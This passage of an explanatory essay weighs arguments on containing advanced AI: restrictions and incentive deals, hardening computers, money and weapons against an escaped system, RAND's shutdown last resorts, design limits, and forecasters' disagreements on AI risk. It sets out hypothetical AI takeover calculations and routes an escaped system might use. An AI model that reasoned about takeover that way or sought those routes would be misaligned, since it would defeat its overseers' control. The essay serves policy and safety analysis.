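Carlsmith largely accepts the first claim but doubts the second. The help might come from many less capable or more specialised systems working with people, including systems that answer questions but don't pursue goals of their own. For example, a program could be superhuman at finding software flaws without being able to run a company or plan a takeover. A set of such tools would still need to cover every important route, including bribery, which a program that only finds software flaws would not detect.

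The third claim is also doubtful. In the chess games at odds, weaker players beat much stronger ones when the handicap was large enough. Carlsmith similarly says that even when a system is far better than humans at hacking, it matters how it compares with the combined defences of many weaker but superhuman systems. No one knows how large an advantage the defenders would need outside chess.

Restrictions can also help without blocking every route to a takeover. Suppose that a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation at 40. If an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 50, and the system will try. If better defences reduce the chance to 30 per cent, the system will cooperate. Its owners could also raise the value of cooperation to 60, and the system would then cooperate even if a takeover had a 50 per cent chance of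 success.

Carlsmith thinks such deals could work with systems that are not too dominant, but their success depends on what a system wants and whether it believes the offer. He considers restrictions most promising for systems that are useful but not yet superintelligent. He thinks people will probably need a mature science of motivation control by the time they build a superintelligence.

### Spies and spam filters

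AI Futures Project takes a similar position on timing. It expects control to be valuable while systems are close to human level, because even mediocre control gives people more time. It also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they expect.

Its main objection is that ordinary computer security relies on assumptions that a superintelligent opponent would break. A company knows that some of its tools, such as its spam filter, aren't plotting against it. It expects attackers to spend much less on attacking it than a government would, and it expects the law to survive the attack, so the attackers will still be criminals whom the police may catch. An intelligence agency can't assume all of this, so it also tries to make sure its own officers aren't working for the enemy.

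AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a person's enemy is either Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, or not Mossad. A good password is enough against anyone else, but nothing is enough against Mossad, so the best strategy is not to have Mossad as an enemy. This strategy corresponds to motivation control.

The comparison is useful, but the joke again assumes an all-powerful opponent. Real intelligence agencies often fail. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. Agencies therefore don't rely only on choosing loyal staff. They also limit what each officer can see, so that one traitor can't betray everything. Espionage is a good argument for using both kinds of control, but it doesn't show that containment is useless against a very skilled opponent.

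### Hardening the world

If a system escapes, its power will depend on how easily it can take over computers, money, materials and people. Hardening means making all of these more difficult to attack, whoever the attacker is, and it would have to be very broad.

| What a system might seek | Where people could block it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's computers | Find and fix software flaws, and replace equipment that no longer gets updates | Software companies and everyone who uses their products |
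| Computing power for copies of itself | Check customers' identities and look for unusual use | Cloud companies |
| Money | Delay large transfers and require a second approval | Banks and payment companies |
| Dangerous biological materials | Screen orders and customers | DNA manufacturers and laboratory suppliers |
| Weapons | Keep their controls off shared networks and require several people to authorise their use | Governments |
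| Human helpers | Train staff and make it easy to report suspicious requests | Employers |

It is unrealistic to expect every organisation to install an important fix in time. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use the same program and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent. If an AI system needs to control only one of them, no matter which, the fix hardly helps.

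But if the system needs at least 50 of them, the same fix works very well, because on average only ten organisations will be vulnerable, and if they fail independently, 50 almost never will be. Hardening can therefore work without being perfect, as long as no single organisation controls too much. The calculation no longer holds if one undiscovered flaw affects all 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor share this concern, citing the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people used it.

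Cost is a further difficulty, because much of a safeguard's benefit goes to people other than the company paying for it. Suppose a breach at a software supplier would do £10 million of damage, of which the supplier would bear only £1 million. A £2 million safeguard that was certain to prevent the breach would be worth buying for society but not for the supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem, and point to steamboats, mining and food, where companies cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear more of the cost.

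They also explain why this may not happen quickly. Investigators can usually tell which company's car caused a crash, but it is much harder to prove that a social media company caused a particular social problem, and regulators have been slow to act. If an escaped AI system used one company's software, another's servers and a third's bank accounts, it might be similarly hard to decide who should pay. Hardening still has a considerable advantage over many AI safety measures because it also protects people against criminals and hostile governments, so it can be worth paying for even if no AI system ever escapes.

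### Last resorts

If hardening failed, people would have to try to stop a system that had already spread. In November 2025, RAND assessed three ways of doing this: detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the system or compete with it for computing power. RAND found serious problems with all three and concluded that existing technical options might not work.

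An electromagnetic pulse used against an AI system would also damage the electricity grids and hospitals that people depend on, while some shielded computers would survive. The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would require many governments and companies to cooperate. They would lose much of their own ability to communicate, and copies of the system could keep running on the machines they were already on. AI tools sent to fight the system would need wide access to other people's computers, which would make them dangerous if they went wrong.

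These findings weaken the argument that people could always turn an AI system off. A system in one building is easy to turn off, and the Live Science writer who proposed cutting off electricity, chips and cooling may be right about most such cases. Shutdown is far more difficult once copies are running in many countries on machines that people need for other purposes. But a system would have to spread that widely first, so the difficulty of the last resorts is mainly a reason to invest in stopping it earlier, when a response would be much less disruptive.

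### Limiting a system by design

People could also avoid giving one system so many abilities and permissions. Suleyman, who wants enforceable limits to come before alignment, proposed this in a November 2025 essay on "humanist superintelligence". These systems would be extremely capable at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, but would have limited scope and autonomy.

Limiting a system's domain reduces what it is able to do, while limiting its autonomy reduces what it can do without permission. A system that diagnoses illness from scans doesn't need to write software or send money, so its developers lose little by leaving those abilities out. Limiting the domain is harder for clean energy research, which may require programming, chemistry and the ability to order equipment. Broadly trained models often give developers the best results, so a medical product may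 be a general model with narrow permissions, and it stays limited only while those permissions are in place.

Customers will often want to give AI agents more permissions. Suppose one company's agent finishes a task in ten minutes, and a rival's does the same work but stops six times for approval. If each approval takes 20 minutes, the safer agent finishes in two hours and ten minutes. Many customers would choose the faster one, especially if both usually get the task right and any serious harm would fall on somebody else.

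Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI complete larger tasks from start to finish "an ever-present temptation", but they expect the risks to act as a natural check because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This is plausible for mistakes that customers notice, such as booking the wrong flight, but less so for rare failures that could be catastrophic. An agent with too much access may work perfectly for years, and each year makes its owner more willing to expand that access. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that if a person has to approve every action, a less safe competitor will win. The same objection applies to Suleyman's limits unless every serious competitor has to accept them.

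## What the two sides disagree about

Whether every serious competitor would accept limits on its AI agents depends more on people than on AI systems. Researchers with opposed views of AI risk have compared their reasons several times, and much of their disagreement is also about people.

In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

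### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, reports on an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposed views carry out together after trying to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

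For eight weeks the participants wrote forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people might not count, so the organisers asked about such disasters separately.

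| Question, with median answers from 2023 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people very unhappy within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
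| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups moved slightly closer, but not always because of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring.

Both groups were about equally confident that very capable AI would exist by 2100, but they differed by four centuries on when it would replace people as the main force in the world. The sceptics therefore seem to expect such AI to gain power very slowly, if at all. The organisers don't fully know why, and list this as a question for further research.

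Each group could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between them. It may explain more of the disagreement among AI researchers in general. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such ideas.

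But people who aren't worried have less reason to read about the subject, so it is unclear whether reading less makes people less worried or being less worried makes them read less. The sceptics of 2023 studied the arguments for weeks, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

### What would change their minds

The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would shift their estimates. To see how this works, suppose that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would then raise her estimate to 28 per cent. Her two possible future estimates must average out to the present one, so if AI doesn't show this ability, her estimate should fall to

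(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157,

or about 16 per cent.

The same arithmetic limits how much the sceptics can expect their estimates to change. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent today can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will raise it to 1 per cent. Expecting only a small change is therefore not a sign of stubbornness.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement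 between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Most of the other useful questions were informative for only one group. A theoretical solution to alignment that experts accepted would reduce the median concerned participant's estimate to 2 per cent, but would leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The most informative question for both groups was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted other superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted well-known alignment researchers.

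AI has improved greatly since 2023, but mostly in ways the participants had said wouldn't change their estimates much. For example, they gave AI a 10 to 20 per cent chance of passing a test about solving novel mathematical problems by 2030. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. Even if these manuscripts pass the test, the median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12 per cent instead of 0.10, and the median concerned participant's would be lower, at 20 per cent instead of about 24.

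The 2026 breaches are closer to what the sceptics asked for, because they were real events rather than theoretical arguments. They don't settle the METR question alone, since breaking into a company's systems doesn't show that a model can also support itself and resist being turned off. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared long after the forecasts were made.

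### Different ways of estimating the same risk

Some of the gap may come from how each group breaks the problem into steps. The sceptics pointed out that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. A concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose that extinction requires five steps, each with a 30 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then

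0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024,

or about 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that survival requires five successes, each with a 95 per cent chance. The chance of extinction is then

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23,

or 23 per cent. None of the individual figures looks extreme, but the answers differ almost a hundredfold.

At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, and checking whether each step is necessary would show which. Persuading a gatekeeper is necessary only if there is no other way out. If a system could also use a software flaw or wait for its owner to connect it, a gatekeeper who can't be persuaded would block only one of three routes.

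The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by noting that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. One reader of *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, thought this was unavoidable for people who predict a break with the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. That is a strong reason to distrust a precise story about how AI takes over, but a weaker reason to be confident that a new kind of machine will behave like the old ones.

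A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. If one side has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Two people with the same information might report the low number if asked what they could be confident of, or the high number if asked what was possible. Some of the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent could have a similar cause, although nobody has measured how much.

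### The joint statement

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. That November, they and several of the scenario's authors nonetheless published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It followed a two-day workshop in July, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. This fits the adversarial collaboration, in which questions about the years to 2030 explained little of the gap.

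The statement's most important agreement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, act independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if someone built and deployed it within ten years, things wouldn't be normal at all.

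The two sides disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it just by improving a model in a laboratory, because the model would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. In November 2025, three of them gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, later than the 2028, 2031 and 2031 they gave when they published the scenario in April.

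Some of what the two sides agreed on is already happening. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with context-management features designed by OpenAI. These scores don't favour either side, because both had allowed for them, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do the corresponding jobs. Both sides also expected AI to remain unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction looks less certain after OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, though this depends on how much people directed the work.

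The two sides are closer on containment than their reputations suggest. In the Asterisk statement, they agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that some controls must work even if alignment fails. They still disagree about whether those controls will hold once AI is far more capable than people.

### Six points in dispute

The dispute over containment comes down to six questions, and the two sides expect to observe different things on each.

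| Question | Expected by people who think AI will stay governable | Expected by people who think containment will fail | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large will the capability gap be? | AI levels off near the best human teams with good tools at tasks such as persuasion | AI keeps pulling ahead, including at persuasion, hacking and strategy | The system |
| How fast will it open? | Progress stays gradual because AI has to learn from real-world use | Progress accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research | The system, and how people run research |
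| Can people survive early failures and learn from them? | Smaller accidents come first and lead to lasting repairs | Repairs teach systems to hide problems, until a failure too large to recover from | Both |
| Will safeguards fail together? | Most failures defeat one safeguard, and the next one holds | One cause, or one capable system, defeats several | Both |
| Will defenders have comparable AI? | Defenders get good tools early and can check their work | The most capable system is the one that needs guarding, and weaker tools can't keep up | Both |
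| Will institutions withhold access under competition? | Careless companies lose customers and licences | Careless companies win customers, and others copy them | People |

An AI system's power depends on its access as well as its capability, so predicting its capability correctly doesn't settle whether it can be contained. Expertise in machine learning is much more useful for predicting the capability gap than for predicting whether a bank or an army will wait for good evidence before connecting a system to something important.

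The same event can also seem to support both sides. OpenAI's repairs after the July 2026 breach suggest that it learned from the failure, but the September incident suggests that it didn't learn enough. Such evidence would be more useful if each side said beforehand what would count against its view, as the forecasters did in 2023. The joint statement reports ongoing work on measures that would distinguish its two possible futures before either arrives.

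### Why the dispute matters for policy

If nobody can contain a superintelligence, it makes sense to let only a few closely watched organisations develop advanced AI, or to ban it altogether. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Its dangers, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies. Central control would concentrate power and make more people depend on the same few systems. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Wide access to advanced AI helps defenders, but it would also give more people the chance to build a system nobody can contain.

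Suppose that central control would reduce the expected damage from 100 to 50 if an uncontainable superintelligence is coming, and raise it from 5 to 15 if not. If the chance that one is coming is *p*, control is worthwhile when

50p > 10(1 − p),

which means when *p* is more than one in six. Someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent should favour control, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent should oppose it. But if the damage from superintelligence would be 10,000, and control would still halve it, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent. The choice therefore depends as much on the size of the damage, and on whether control would really halve it, as on the probability. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policy response, since both were "too damn high".

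Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reason in much the same way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can develop it safely. They measure the size of a training run by its total number of calculations:

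- The coalition would forbid runs above 10^24 calculations.
- It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10^15 calculations a second and runs at half its capacity, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the upper limit and about two weeks to reach the lower one.

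Better methods would weaken these limits. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a training run at the upper limit would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computing. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into such methods too, though checking compliance would be harder than counting chips.

They also explain why the agreement would have to cover the whole world. They estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

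The proposal shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry about central control. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up some benefits of AI and America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. Weighing all of this together, they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous, but they accept that the political will for a halt doesn't yet exist. A halt would also require a good deal of trust or verification between rivals. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people need enough stability among competing powers before they can build a world in which humans keep meaningful agency alongside AI.

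### Measures both sides accept

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors didn't have to settle their main disagreement to agree on a substantial list of measures:

- Companies shouldn't let current AI systems control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on their own.
- Developers should publish their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe.
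- Independent auditors should test models during training as well as afterwards.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers, and hire people who can follow the technology.
- Researchers should keep working on alignment and on controls that don't depend on it.
- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

Both sides also think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use them. This differs from the proposed halt, although the halt would allow existing models to spread. The *AI 2027* side adds that it may eventually make sense to give AI systems important responsibilities, once someone has rigorously shown that they are aligned or adequately controlled.
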